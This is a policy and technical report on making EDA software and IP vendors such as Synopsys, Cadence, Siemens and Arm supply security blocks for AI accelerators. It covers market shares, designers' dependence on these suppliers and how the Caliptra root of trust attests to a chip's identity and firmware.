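# Requiring on-chip security blocks through chip design software and IP vendors

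## Chip design tools, licensed circuit blocks and on-chip security

Electronic design automation (EDA) is the software that engineers use to design, verify and lay out computer chips. Three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, sell most of it, and nearly every advanced chip passes through their programs before it is manufactured. Chip designers also license ready-made circuit designs, called IP cores (IP for "intellectual property"), from other firms to use in their own chips. The best-known of these IP vendors is the British company Arm. AI accelerators, chips built mainly to train or run AI models, go through the same design process as phone chips and depend on the same suppliers.

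Some researchers want every AI accelerator to include a small security circuit, so that an outsider could check which chip it is, what software it is running and perhaps what country it is in. Their proposals mostly rely on the firms that design the chips, such as NVIDIA and AMD, to add the circuit. Alternatively, those firms' suppliers could include it by default in their design software or licensed cores. Whether that is realistic depends first on which stages of chipmaking the suppliers are involved in.

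### From idea to factory

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides chipmaking into thirteen stages, from planning to volume production. Its example of current scale is AMD's MI455X accelerator, which has 320 billion transistors, too many to draw by hand, on 12 separate pieces of silicon. Planners set targets for performance, power, area and cost, and architects divide the chip into blocks and give each block a share of the surface.

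Engineers then write the RTL (register-transfer level), code that describes how data moves through the chip's logic on each clock cycle, usually in SystemVerilog. SystemVerilog looks like a programming language, but *How a chip is designed* points out that its purpose is to describe a circuit, not to carry out a task. Wong and colleagues estimate that the design company custom-writes about 20 to 30% of the RTL in most modern systems-on-chip. The rest comes from older designs and from IP vendors, which supply components such as processor cores (Arm), memory and USB controllers (Synopsys), and cryptographic circuits (smaller firms). The custom share in a large AI accelerator may well differ.

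Testing comes next and takes up to 70% of the effort on some projects. EDA simulators run the RTL in software, feed it millions of inputs and compare the results with a reference model. Formal tools prove mathematically that a property holds in every state the circuit can reach. Engineers use them, for instance, to prove that only privileged software can access a given register, the kind of guarantee a security circuit needs. After testing, the company freezes the RTL and accepts only bug fixes. Adding a new block after the freeze would mean redoing some of the testing, the most expensive part of the job.

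In synthesis, an EDA program turns the frozen text into a netlist, the list of logic gates and the connections between them. The program builds the netlist from small standard circuits that suit one manufacturing process. Foundries are companies that manufacture chips to other firms' designs; TSMC in Taiwan is the largest. Each foundry issues a process design kit (PDK), a set of files that define for the design software what the foundry's process allows. According to *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026), foundries develop these kits with the EDA firms about 24 months before production starts, and a 3-nanometer process comes with more than 25,000 design rules.

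Once the kit is loaded, place-and-route software positions every gate and draws the billions of wires between them. This takes dozens of attempts over two to three months. The design then goes through sign-off, the final checks it must pass before a foundry accepts it. Timing software checks that each signal arrives on time. Other programs check the power supply, compare the layout with the foundry's rules and confirm that the layout matches the netlist. EDA firms write all of these programs, but the foundry decides which ones it accepts for sign-off. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all require a clean result from Calibre, a Siemens product.

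The design company then sends the finished layout to the foundry as one very large file, a step called tape-out. The foundry makes its masks from the file and needs three to four months to produce wafers. According to Kundojjala and colleagues, an error found only in the finished silicon costs $50 million to $100 million at the leading edge and delays the product by 6 to 12 months. Designers therefore have good reason to be wary of any circuit they did not ask for.

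### What the suppliers sell

Vendors license IP cores in three forms. Some cores come as source code, usually RTL, which the customer synthesizes with its own tools along with the rest of the chip. The customer can read and change this code unless the vendor has encrypted it. Other cores, often high-speed links and memory interfaces, come as a finished layout for one foundry's process, which the customer places on the chip unchanged. The third form is the right to implement an instruction set, the list of commands that a type of processor can execute, and includes no circuit design. Apple, for example, designs its own processors, including their layout, to run Arm's instruction set.

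Synopsys, in Sunnyvale, California, released the first commercial synthesis program in 1987 and is also a large IP vendor. In July 2025 it completed its purchase of Ansys, which makes engineering simulation software (Synopsys, 2025).

Cadence, based in San Jose, California, formed in 1988 through the merger of two software firms and became known for its layout and place-and-route tools. It also licenses IP cores and sells large machines that imitate a chip's behavior before the chip is built.

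Siemens EDA is the former Mentor Graphics, which the Munich-based industrial group Siemens bought in 2017 for $4.5 billion. Its strongest product is Calibre.

Arm, which has its head office in Cambridge, United Kingdom (Arm, 2026), licenses processor cores and the instruction set behind them. It has also begun to sell its own server processor (heise online, *ARM*), which puts it in competition with some of its licensees.

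Two of the four parent companies are American, one is German and one is British, so a US rule would not apply to all of them in the same way.

### Roots of trust and attestation

A root of trust is a small protected circuit that holds a chip's secret keys and checks the first code the chip runs. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses the iPhone as its example. Apple's security module, the Secure Enclave, ensures that only legitimate firmware (the low-level software that starts a device) and a legitimate operating system can run on the phone. Apple digitally signs each release with a secret key, and the hardware checks the signature. If someone alters the system software, the signature no longer matches and the phone will not start it.

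This protects the device, but people elsewhere learn nothing from it. With attestation, the chip signs a statement of its identity and the software it is running, which an outsider can verify. On its current data-center chips, NVIDIA says, a program on the server collects measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, and the GPU signs them with certificates that trace back to NVIDIA's root of trust. An NVIDIA online service then compares the signed evidence with the values NVIDIA recorded when it built the firmware and returns a pass or a fail. Fleet Intelligence, the NVIDIA monitoring service that runs these checks, supports attestation on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on the older Hopper chips.

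The market leader already ships the basic parts, but they serve customers who want the check to succeed, while a smuggler wants it to fail. CNAS cautions that firms do not typically design commercial versions of these circuits to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical possession of the chip.

### Why put them in AI accelerators

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) developed the idea of using such circuits for AI policy and introduced the term "on-chip governance mechanisms". Its central proposal is a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware and software are valid and up to date. Where the rules require an operating licence, it would also check that the chip holds a current one, in the form of a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. If either check failed, the chip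 would stop working. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years of technical work to achieve adequate security.

The nearest-term use of on-chip security is enforcing export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, has had no reliable way to learn who holds a chip after export. CNAS recounts one case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips through a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. Location verification, which checks that a chip is in or near the place its exporter reported, would make such smuggling harder. A server at a known place sends the chip a short message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply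 time limits how far away the chip can be. Light in optical fiber covers roughly 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a signal that makes the round trip within 10 milliseconds can have traveled no more than about 1,000 kilometers each way.

As *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains, the operator of a chip can add delay but cannot make a signal travel faster than physics allows. A fast reply therefore shows that the chip is near, but a slow reply does not show that it is far. The method needs trustworthy servers close to where the chips should be. It also needs a way to confirm that the reply came from the chip in question and not from another chip left behind in Malaysia. A secret key inside the chip can help with this.

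The other main use is to verify claims about what people do with their chips. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the idea its present, broader form in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. Besides location checks and licences, they describe hardware that could support reports of how much computation a developer used to train a model, or how many accelerators it had connected, without exposing the model. They argue that hardware is a good place to apply rules because chips, unlike data or algorithms, cannot be copied and sent around the world. High-end data-center AI chips also made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule could leave almost every other product alone. They leave several problems open, including physical tampering, the privacy of chip owners, cost and the time it takes to get new hardware into use.

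Researchers disagree about how ready these mechanisms are, partly because they are judging different things. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and power that regulators could adapt. It also cites an assessment that on-chip governance mechanisms have "low technological readiness" because there are no working prototypes. The components exist, but nobody has yet combined them into a complete, hardened mechanism. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of security blocks through an accelerator so that an attacker could not disable the mechanism at a single point. The design would fit existing chip-making processes, according to the paper, but would still take considerable work from the leading accelerator designers, and a flaw in the blocks could shut out legitimate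 users.

CNAS also cites the Clipper chip as a warning. This US National Security Agency device supposedly improved security but contained a back door through which officials could read private data. Buyers who remember it will want to know who holds the keys to any new security block.

### Three meanings of "by default"

CNAS addressed its recommendations to government and to chip companies. It also suggested that outside laboratories could develop some components for chip firms to integrate later, but its example was a tamper-proof enclosure, not a circuit design. Two later papers cover related measures but do not propose adding security hardware through design suppliers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) places advanced EDA software and IP cores in its top tier of items to control, alongside the most advanced lithography machines, and so treats them as goods to track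 and withhold. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists a requirement that new AI chips contain governance hardware and that someone verify it, but places this under chip manufacturing. The proposal examined here combines these ideas by having EDA firms and IP vendors put a root of trust or an attestation circuit into AI chips by default. This report calls any such circuit a "security block."

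"By default" can mean that the supplier includes a security block in its catalogue at no extra charge, and the designer can choose whether to use it. This removes price as an obstacle, but a designer who uses the block still has to integrate and test it.

It can also mean including the block by default but letting the designer remove it. The design software adds the block to every AI accelerator, or the vendor ships it inside a core the customer is already buying. Designers are then more likely to keep the block, because removing it takes a deliberate step.

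In the strictest sense, requiring an on-chip security block means making it a condition of using the design software or licensed IP. The software will not produce a netlist or final layout without the block, or the IP licence forbids the customer to manufacture a chip that lacks it.

How strict the default must be depends on whom the block is meant to constrain. In the Malaysian case the adversary was a buyer, and the chip's designer had no interest in hiding where the chips went. A free offer or a removable default could be enough for such a designer, provided the block itself withstands attack. A designer who wants to escape verification will decline the offer or delete the default, so only a condition of use would hinder them.

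NVIDIA's monitoring service has already moved from one end of this range to the other, although it is software from a chip seller, not a circuit from a design supplier. It was opt-in when NVIDIA first described it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*, and it is still free. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA said it would require "neocloud" customers (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the service, according to Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

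No known law requires EDA firms or IP vendors to offer security blocks for free, include them as a removable default, or make them a condition of use. The closest measure is the Chip Security Act, which would apply to advanced AI chips sent abroad, but not to the tools and cores used to design them. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland, December 2026) reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill.

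## How far AI chip designers depend on these suppliers

A supplier can put a security block only into chips whose designers buy from it. Market share is the usual evidence of how widely designers depend on these suppliers, and published figures for the combined share of Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens range from 74% to over 85%. The figures differ mostly because analysts define the market differently, and none is specific to AI accelerators.

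### Market shares and what they count

Synopsys had 32% of the world market for chip design software in 2024, Cadence 29% and Siemens 13%, according to TrendForce's *Five-Year-Old Chinese EDA Firm Univista Sets Sights on IPO* (2025). A few months earlier, the Taiwanese research firm's *U.S. Reportedly Lifts Export Curbs on EDA Software to China* (2025) gave 31%, 30% and 13%. Both sets of figures add up to 74%, but neither article defines the market.

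Kundojjala and colleagues put the combined share of Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA at over 85% of industry revenue in 2025. They count $8 billion for Synopsys, $5.3 billion for Cadence and an estimated $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion for Siemens EDA, out of $18 billion. Two choices push the share up. Synopsys's $8 billion includes Ansys, which it did not own in 2024. The $18 billion also appears to exclude Arm, because it leaves little more than $2 billion for all other firms combined. A group of IP vendors that includes Arm took in $1.2 billion in the second quarter of 2025 alone, according to *Electronic System Design Industry Posts $5.7 Billion in Revenue in Q2 2026* (2026) from the ESD Alliance, the industry's trade association.

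The alliance's totals suggest a larger market. Its January and April 2026 reports give $5.6 billion for the third quarter of 2025 and $5.5 billion for the fourth. With about $5.1 billion in each of the first two quarters, the year comes to roughly $21.2 billion. The three large firms hold 73 to 75% of that total, almost exactly the share TrendForce reports. The match may be partly coincidence, since the years differ and some of Ansys's revenue may fall outside the alliance's categories.

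The alliance's latest figures, for the second quarter of 2026, divide the revenue as follows:

| Category | Revenue ($ million) | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-aided engineering (mainly tools for describing and testing a design) | 2,077.6 | +7.7% |
| Physical design and verification of chips | 818.3 | +16.6% |
| Circuit boards and multi-chip modules | 364.2 | −15.4% |
| IP cores | 2,199.0 | +20.4% |
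| Services | 251.7 | +25.1% |
| Total | 5,710.8 | +12.2% |

IP cores brought in 39% of the revenue and grew about three times as fast as design software. Two-thirds of the IP revenue went to the group that includes Arm. Synopsys and Cadence also license cores, but they do not dominate that market as they do design software. Kundojjala and colleagues put their annual IP revenue at about $1.7 billion and over $0.7 billion, respectively. A single percentage for "EDA and IP" therefore mixes two markets with different leaders. ESD Alliance figures do not show each firm's share, because firms submit their data confidentially and the alliance publishes only category totals.

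### Tools with one dominant supplier and tools with two

Shares of the whole market also hide large differences between one type of tool and another. Kundojjala and colleagues give these estimates, which they say have hardly moved in a decade outside place-and-route:

| Type of tool | Main products and shares | Choice for the designer |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | Synopsys Design Compiler, 84–85% | Limited |
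| Timing sign-off | Synopsys PrimeTime, over 90% | Very limited |
| Physical verification | Siemens Calibre, over 85% | Very limited |
| Analog circuit design | Cadence Virtuoso, no credible competitor | Almost none |
| Place-and-route | Synopsys Fusion Compiler, Cadence Innovus | Real |
| Simulation | Synopsys VCS, 45–50%; Cadence Xcelium, 40–45% | Real |
| Emulation (hardware that imitates the chip) | Cadence Palladium, 55–60%; Synopsys ZeBu, 35–40% | Real |

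A supplier's market share matters most at the step where a default security block would enter the design. A default in synthesis would reach most advanced designs through Synopsys alone. In place-and-route, two competitors would have to act. Cadence gained 10 to 15 percentage points of that market between 2015 and 2020, which shows that designers will change products. Simulators and emulators only test a design, so a large share of those markets gives a supplier no direct way to insert a circuit.

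Siemens owes part of its position to the foundries that insist on its Calibre checker, though a foundry could in principle accept another. According to ABI Research, a technology consultancy, TSMC expanded its partnerships with all three EDA firms in September 2025 to certify their tools for its latest processes. A foundry that wanted a security block in every chip might have more leverage over designers than Siemens does.

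Vendors' statements about usage suggest a wider reach than their revenue shares do. Synopsys told investors in 2016 that every 10- and 7-nanometer tape-out so far had used its tools. Cadence said in 2022 that all of the 20 largest semiconductor companies used its digital design software. Both can be true, because customers combine tools from several firms in one project. In 2023 Synopsys claimed that about two-thirds of 3-nanometer designs relied exclusively on its tools. If so, the rest used at least one competitor's product.

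Competition is stronger in interface cores, the ready-made circuits that connect a chip to its memory or to other chips. Synopsys had no cores ready for Intel's 18A manufacturing process when customers began designing for it, and Kundojjala and colleagues report that Cadence won the early business. Cadence's best-selling cores include interfaces for HBM4, the stacked memory used next to AI processors, and high-speed links between chips. So a designer starting on a new process can switch core vendors more easily than synthesis programs, at least before layout begins.

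### What each designer buys

The next table shows what is known about seven companies that design AI accelerators. The shares of computing power come from Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, which converts every chip shipped in the fourth quarter of 2025 into NVIDIA H100 equivalents. Each share is a percentage of the combined total for the five companies it counts. A dash means that the item is unconfirmed, not necessarily that the company keeps it secret.

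| Designer | Share of AI compute shipped | Design tools | Licensed processor, memory or link cores | Root of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 65.5% | Synopsys, and probably others | — | Certificates trace back to NVIDIA; designer of the circuit unconfirmed |
| Google, with design partners | 21.6% | Full set of EDA tools; a partner may hold the licences | — | — |
| AMD | 5.0% | Synopsys and Cadence have competed for its main contract | — | — |
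| Amazon | 4.9% | Synopsys, and probably others | Synopsys cores, in chips that neither company has named | — |
| Huawei | 2.9% | US rules restrict sales to it; current tools unconfirmed | — | — |
| Microsoft | Not counted | Full set of EDA tools | — | — |
| Meta | Not counted | Full set of EDA tools | — | — |

Chip designers' dependence on design tools is the easiest to document. Kundojjala and colleagues write that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all need a complete set of EDA tools for their custom chips. They also write that AMD had overlapping tool contracts after buying the chipmaker Xilinx in 2022, and that Synopsys and Cadence then competed for the combined business, but they don't say which company won it.

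Google's case is more complicated, because the company that designs an accelerator does not always hold the software licence. Broadcom, Google's long-standing partner on its TPU accelerators, is one of the firms that take customers' designs through to manufacture. These firms hold EDA licences on behalf of the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centers. If a licence required a security block, the partner would have to meet that requirement and enforce it in its contract with the client. Some hyperscalers are also taking this work in-house. Cadence says an unnamed hyperscaler chose its tools for the first AI chip that the hyperscaler took through tape-out itself, and Synopsys describes a US hyperscaler that produced a 2-nanometer test chip using only Synopsys tools.

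Amazon is the only confirmed buyer of licensed cores in the table. On September 30, 2026, Synopsys (2026) announced a multi-year agreement worth more than $1 billion, under which Amazon will license cores adapted to its needs and use more Synopsys design software. CNA's *Synopsys, Amazon Web Services sign chip design licensing deal* reports that the companies did not say which chips would contain the cores. The deal may not involve Amazon's Trainium accelerators, because Amazon also makes Graviton general-purpose processors and Nitro chips for networking and security.

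A common mistake in judging dependence on Arm is to count licensed cores that are not on the AI accelerator itself. Amazon's Graviton server processor uses Arm cores, but it is a separate chip from Trainium, Amazon's accelerator. A security block in a server's main processor might help to check the server, but it would not identify or disable the accelerator next to it.

### An estimate of reach

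One can combine the table into a rough estimate. For a given component, let s be a designer's share of AI compute shipped, and let b equal 1 if that designer buys the component from an outside supplier for its accelerators and 0 if it does not. The reach R of a block carried by that component is the sum over all designers:

R = Σ s × b

The estimate is an upper limit on what a default could achieve, because it assumes that every supplier of the component includes the block and that designers do not remove it. It also assumes that Huawei buys nothing relevant, because the United States has restricted American companies' sales to it since 2019. If Huawei still uses older copies of Western tools, a new default would probably not reach those copies either.

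| Component carrying the block | Confirmed buyers only | All designers except Huawei buy it | All except Huawei and NVIDIA buy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design tools from the three large firms | 97.1% | 97.1% | Does not apply: NVIDIA buys them |
| High-speed interface cores | 4.9% at most | 97.1% | 31.5% |
| Arm processor cores | 0% | 97.1% | 31.5% |

On current evidence, AI chip designers depend far more on design tools than on interface or Arm cores. Every designer in the count except Huawei needs the tools, so R is 65.5 + 21.6 + 5.0 + 4.9, or about 97%. Amazon is the only confirmed buyer of interface cores, and its 4.9% counts only if some of the Synopsys cores go into Trainium. No purchase of an Arm core for an accelerator is confirmed, so the lower end is zero.

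The true figures for cores are almost certainly higher than the confirmed ones. Wong and colleagues estimate that companies write little RTL themselves. This suggests that buying cores is normal, although some of the rest is reused in-house designs, and accelerators may differ from other chips. Kundojjala and colleagues attribute the growth of Cadence's business selling cores partly to memory interfaces and chip-to-chip links of the kind AI chips need.

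The share of compute that interface cores reach depends mostly on NVIDIA. If NVIDIA buys these cores for its accelerators, it adds 65.5 percentage points to their reach, whereas AMD and Amazon together add less than 10. If NVIDIA designs its own, a security block included by default in the cores other designers buy would cover less than a third of the compute shipped. Arm's reach also depends mostly on NVIDIA. The most useful missing fact in this comparison is whether an outside supplier provides any circuit on NVIDIA's data-center GPUs that could house a security block. The next most useful is the same fact about Google's chips, which account for 21.6 points.

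These shares are uncertain because they cover only one quarter and designers seldom publish unit sales. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, says the uncertainty in its own sales estimates is "often" significant. It also leaves Meta's and Microsoft's chips out of its data on who owns AI chips because the two companies make far fewer than Google and Amazon. Meta and Microsoft may have increased their output since 2025. A ten-point error in NVIDIA's share would change the totals, but design tools would still cover a much larger share of chips than confirmed purchases of cores.

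A single firm's default would reach less than the 97%. If Synopsys alone added a block in synthesis, and its 85% share of synthesis tools applied evenly across AI designers, the block's reach would be about 82% (0.85 × 97.1). Some designers could then avoid it by switching to Cadence. A single vendor's block would be even easier to avoid in interface cores, because a designer could turn to several other vendors, such as Rambus, or design its own circuit.

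### From market share to control

A supplier's reach is the number of designers it could deliver a block to. The supplier's ability to make them accept the block depends on how easily they can stop using it as a supplier and how hard they can bargain.

Leaving a design software vendor is difficult. Design steps are done in sequence, so a team that changes its synthesis tool must repeat place-and-route, sign-off and physical verification, as Kundojjala and colleagues explain. Customers used to buy tools outright and could keep using an old version when money was short. Between about 2005 and 2015 the vendors moved to fixed-term licences, so a customer that stops paying now loses access. Annual retention is above 95% for core tools and above 99% for sign-off and analog tools. Customers pay price rises of 3 to 7% a year, which are typically built into their contracts.

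This is good evidence that the suppliers have power over prices, but weaker evidence that they have power over what goes into a chip. Customers would have reason to fight an extra circuit harder than a price rise, because a circuit takes up silicon area, needs testing and might contain a fault that ruins a tape-out. No vendor is known to have made an unwanted circuit a condition of using its tools, so this power remains untested. A vendor that tried it alone would also give its competitors a selling point. In practice the three firms would have to act together, and agreeing on contract terms would risk an antitrust case. A legal requirement that bound all three would avoid both problems.

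Large customers have bargaining power, though less than their size suggests. According to Kundojjala and colleagues, a customer typically announces that it is evaluating a competitor, the current vendor offers a discount of 15 to 25%, and the customer stays. Most evaluations are therefore negotiating tactics. Sales teams have learned to recognize them, but vendors still give discounts to keep the customer. Intel alone provided 12.6% of Synopsys's revenue in its 2024 financial year, or $772 million. Broadcom's custom-chip group spends an estimated $200 million to $500 million a year on tools, cores and emulation hardware.

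The biggest AI companies have become some of the vendors' most important customers. Cadence attributes 45% of its EDA demand to systems companies, a category that includes hyperscalers and others, such as Apple and Tesla, that design chips for their own products. Amazon's deal with Synopsys is worth more than half of the $1.75 billion that Synopsys's cores business earned in its most recent financial year, although Amazon will spread the payments over several years. Synopsys is tailoring cores to Amazon's specifications and will earn royalties as production grows, which would give it a direct interest in Amazon shipping as many chips as possible. A customer with that much influence could either ask for a security block or refuse one.

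Hyperscalers also matter as buyers of finished accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If those five wanted accelerators with a particular block, NVIDIA would have a commercial reason to provide it whatever its tool suppliers did. EDA firms would also be reluctant to impose a block that these buyers opposed.

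### NVIDIA's stake in Synopsys and Arm's own chips

NVIDIA, the largest seller of AI chips, bought $2 billion of Synopsys shares at $414.79 each in December 2025. The purchase was part of a partnership that Synopsys (2025) said would use NVIDIA's processors to speed up its engineering software. Both companies' chief executives called the partnership non-exclusive, and Synopsys's chief executive said the company would work on similar terms with AMD or Intel. The German stock-market site AktienCheck, relying on a secondary report of the regulatory filing, reported in *Synopsys Aktienanalyse* (2026) that NVIDIA had cut its holding by 9.7% to 4,354,077 shares by September 30, 2026. AktienCheck's *Nvidias geheimes Aktiendepot* valued the remaining shares at $1.9 billion.

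That is a small minority stake in a company that paid about $35 billion for Ansys alone, and nothing in the announcement gives NVIDIA a say over what Synopsys's tools or cores contain. The commercial ties may matter more than the shares. Synopsys (2026) marked the partnership's first anniversary by showing design agents that run on a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron AI models, and Siemens has an arrangement to use NVIDIA's AI software in its EDA tools. NVIDIA depends on Synopsys to design its chips, but Synopsys also increasingly depends on NVIDIA's hardware and models to improve its products. If Synopsys tried to put a block into NVIDIA's accelerators against NVIDIA's wishes, it would risk this wider partnership as well as a licence renewal.

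NVIDIA's stake in Synopsys could also make other chip designers less willing to accept a voluntary default. AMD might reasonably ask whether a Synopsys block reflected NVIDIA's preferences, or whether NVIDIA would learn about competing chips from how the block works. There is no evidence of either. An independent specification and outside testing would be the obvious way to address these concerns, and a government that wanted a default would probably have to arrange them.

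Arm has a similar problem for a different reason, since its own server processor competes with some of its licensees' chips. If those licensees accepted a mandatory root of trust from Arm, they would be relying on a competitor for the most sensitive part of their chips. Arm now also has a more direct route, because it can build whatever block it likes into the server processors it sells. This would reach AI accelerators only if Arm sold those too.

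## What the security block does and what governance would add to it

A supplier adding a security block to AI chips would probably start from an existing root of trust. Caliptra, an open-source design for data-center chips, is the easiest to examine because anyone can read its specifications and code. It began in the Open Compute Project, through which companies share data-center hardware designs, and the CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation project, now hosts the code. Caliptra's technical committee consists of AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA (CHIPS Alliance, 2025), and so includes the three largest suppliers of AI compute. Their membership suggests that the main designers can agree on a common root of trust, but it does not show that their accelerators contain Caliptra.

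### How Caliptra identifies a chip

Caliptra is a small computer inside a larger chip, with its own processor, memory and cryptographic circuits. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specifies what this block does from manufacture onwards.

Each chip has a unique device secret, a random number that no other chip should have and that software can never read. The chip can generate the secret's 512-bit seed itself in the factory, or the manufacturer can supply one. Fuses, which can be set once and never reset, hold the seed in scrambled form. At every power-on, Caliptra's hardware unscrambles the seed, derives the first key from it and erases the unscrambled copy.

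Caliptra then runs a program from read-only memory, which nobody can rewrite after the foundry makes the chip. This program loads the first updatable firmware and checks that both the chip's manufacturer and its owner signed it. The fuses also hold a fingerprint of the manufacturer's public keys, so an attacker cannot substitute other keys. Because an old release can have a genuine signature and a known security hole, the program also rejects firmware below a minimum version, unless the manufacturer has turned this check off.

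Before a new piece of firmware runs, the code already running computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the firmware changes. Engineers call this a measurement. Some of Caliptra's registers record every measurement since power-on. Code can add to these registers but cannot erase what they contain, because each new entry goes in by hashing it together with the old value:

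new value = hash(old value, measurement)

Caliptra also uses each measurement to make a new secret. The method follows an industry standard called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine). Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) defines its basic output as a value derived from the device secret and the identity of the first measured code. Let KDF be a key-derivation function, which mixes a secret with other data in a way that nobody can reverse. The general step is then

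S(next) = KDF(S(current), M)

where S is the secret belonging to a stage of start-up and M is the measurement of the stage that follows. Caliptra's chain has four links. The version below leaves out the fixed text labels that the read-only program described in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* adds at each step.

| Stage | Derivation | What goes in |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's identity | S0 = KDF(U) | U, the unique device secret |
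| Owner's identity | S1 = KDF(S0, F) | F, a random value the owner can burn into the chip on delivery |
| First updatable firmware | S2 = KDF(S1, M1) | M1, which covers that firmware, the keys that signed it and settings such as whether debugging is on |
| Main firmware | S3 = KDF(S2, M2) | M2, the measurement of the main firmware |

As a toy example, suppose KDF(S, M) means "multiply S by 7, add M and keep the last two digits". A chip with the secret 42 loads a program with measurement 15, then another with measurement 60. Since 7 × 42 + 15 = 309, its first derived secret is 09, and since 7 × 9 + 60 = 123, its second is 23. If someone tampers with the first program so that its measurement becomes 16, the two secrets become 10 and 30. A chip with the secret 43 that loads the correct programs gets 16 and 72. The final secret therefore depends on the chip, everything it has loaded and the loading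 order.

Caliptra generates a pair of keys, one private and one public, from each secret. Each stage's private key signs a certificate for the next stage's public key, and the certificate lists the next stage's measurements. The read-only program erases its own private keys after use, so firmware that loads later cannot sign with them.

To check a chip, an outside verifier sends it a fresh random number, called a nonce. Caliptra signs the nonce with a key at the end of the chain and returns the signature along with the certificates. The verifier starts from the manufacturer's certificate for that chip and checks the signatures stage by stage. It compares each measurement with the value for known-good firmware. It also confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, because otherwise someone could replay an old report.

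The history registers allow a stricter check. CHIPS Alliance gives the example of three firmware versions, A, B and C, of which only B is flawed. A chip could update from A to B to C without restarting, and a check of its current firmware would find only C. The verifier can request a log of the updates, recompute the register's value from it and see whether B ever ran. B could tamper with other records while running, but it could not remove itself from the register.

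### What Caliptra needs from the chip around it

These guarantees hold only if the designer of the surrounding chip meets certain requirements. CHIPS Alliance requires the designer to insert, before tape-out, the key that scrambles the fuses, unless the chip generates that key from its own physical variations. The designer must also report measurements of all changeable code to Caliptra and confirm that the netlist still matches the RTL. The netlist check is necessary because synthesis software removes logic that looks redundant, and some of Caliptra's protection consists of deliberate duplication. CHIPS Alliance also advises the manufacturer to have policies that keep the factory from programming the same secret into several chips. For most of the requirements, the evidence CHIPS Alliance asks for is the designer's own "statement of conformance".

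Caliptra's list of threats includes the possibility that the surrounding chip sends it false measurements, but gives no countermeasure. This gap is tolerable for a cloud company buying chips from a reputable maker, since the maker wants the measurements to be right. It matters more for a government that imposes the block on a reluctant designer, because that designer could install a perfect copy of Caliptra and feed it false measurements.

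Microsoft hired the security company NCC Group to review the code of the read-only program and the firmware, and NCC Group (2023) reported that the developers had correctly fixed every finding by October 13 of that year. The review came before the 2.x versions, which added post-quantum signatures and the option of managing the whole chip's start-up. It also covered only code, so it gives no assurance about any company's finished silicon.

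### Commercial equivalents and their size

Chip designers can license a root of trust instead of integrating an open one. Rambus' *Going Beyond the Requirements of a Root of Trust for Measurement* presents the company's RT-660 core as suitable for the same uses as Caliptra and others. Synopsys and Arm also sell security cores, as does Cadence through Secure-IC, a French security firm. Comparable figures for these products' areas and certification levels are unconfirmed, so the open designs give the best indication of how much chip area a block takes.

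CHIPS Alliance expects Caliptra to take up less than one square millimeter of a large chip. OpenTitan, another open-source project, has designed a complete stand-alone security chip with its own processor, memory and peripherals. OpenTitan's *CHIP_EARLGREY_ASIC Synthesis Results* (2024) lists it at about 4.3 million gate equivalents, which measure a circuit's size in simple logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is about 17 million transistors, or 0.02% of the 80 billion in an NVIDIA H100. Silicon area is therefore a weak objection to a single block, and the costs of integrating and testing it are more serious.

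Certification is less useful for comparing cores than it appears. The main US standard for cryptographic hardware, FIPS 140, has four levels, and the higher ones require physical protection. Under Caliptra's specification, certification applies to the product that contains the block, because the core comes as source code and its resistance to physical attack depends on the chip's layout. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) found only four devices with the top rating, all of them complete modules with tamper-responsive enclosures, sold by IBM and a company called Private Machines. A rule requiring a "certified root of trust" would have to specify whether the certification applies to the core, the chip or the module.

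### What attestation leaves out

Attestation covers a chip's identity and firmware, but not its location, its user or how much computing it has done. It also does not normally cover the AI model or training program that a customer loads later.

Petrie and Aarne describe how companies such as Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are trying to extend the record to workloads. In EQTY's approach, hardware keys in the processor and GPU sign a record of the software on the machine at the start, and another key signs the code and data that a developer loads for training. An auditor with the full logs can then check how the developer trained a model. The method needs no new hardware, but it covers only the training that a developer chooses to record, so the developer could train another model on the same chips without a record.

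Location checks, usage licences and compute metering each need something more:

| Function | What a root of trust already provides | Circuit to add | Keys to add | Connection to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | A device key that signs a nonce | A fast way to reply; to enforce a location rule, also a reliable clock and a way to stop the chip | None for an outside check; the trusted servers' public keys if the chip enforces the rule itself | A network route to nearby servers |
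| Usage licensing | Random numbers and signature checks | An allowance counter and a switch on some essential function | The licensing authority's public key | A route for requests and licences |
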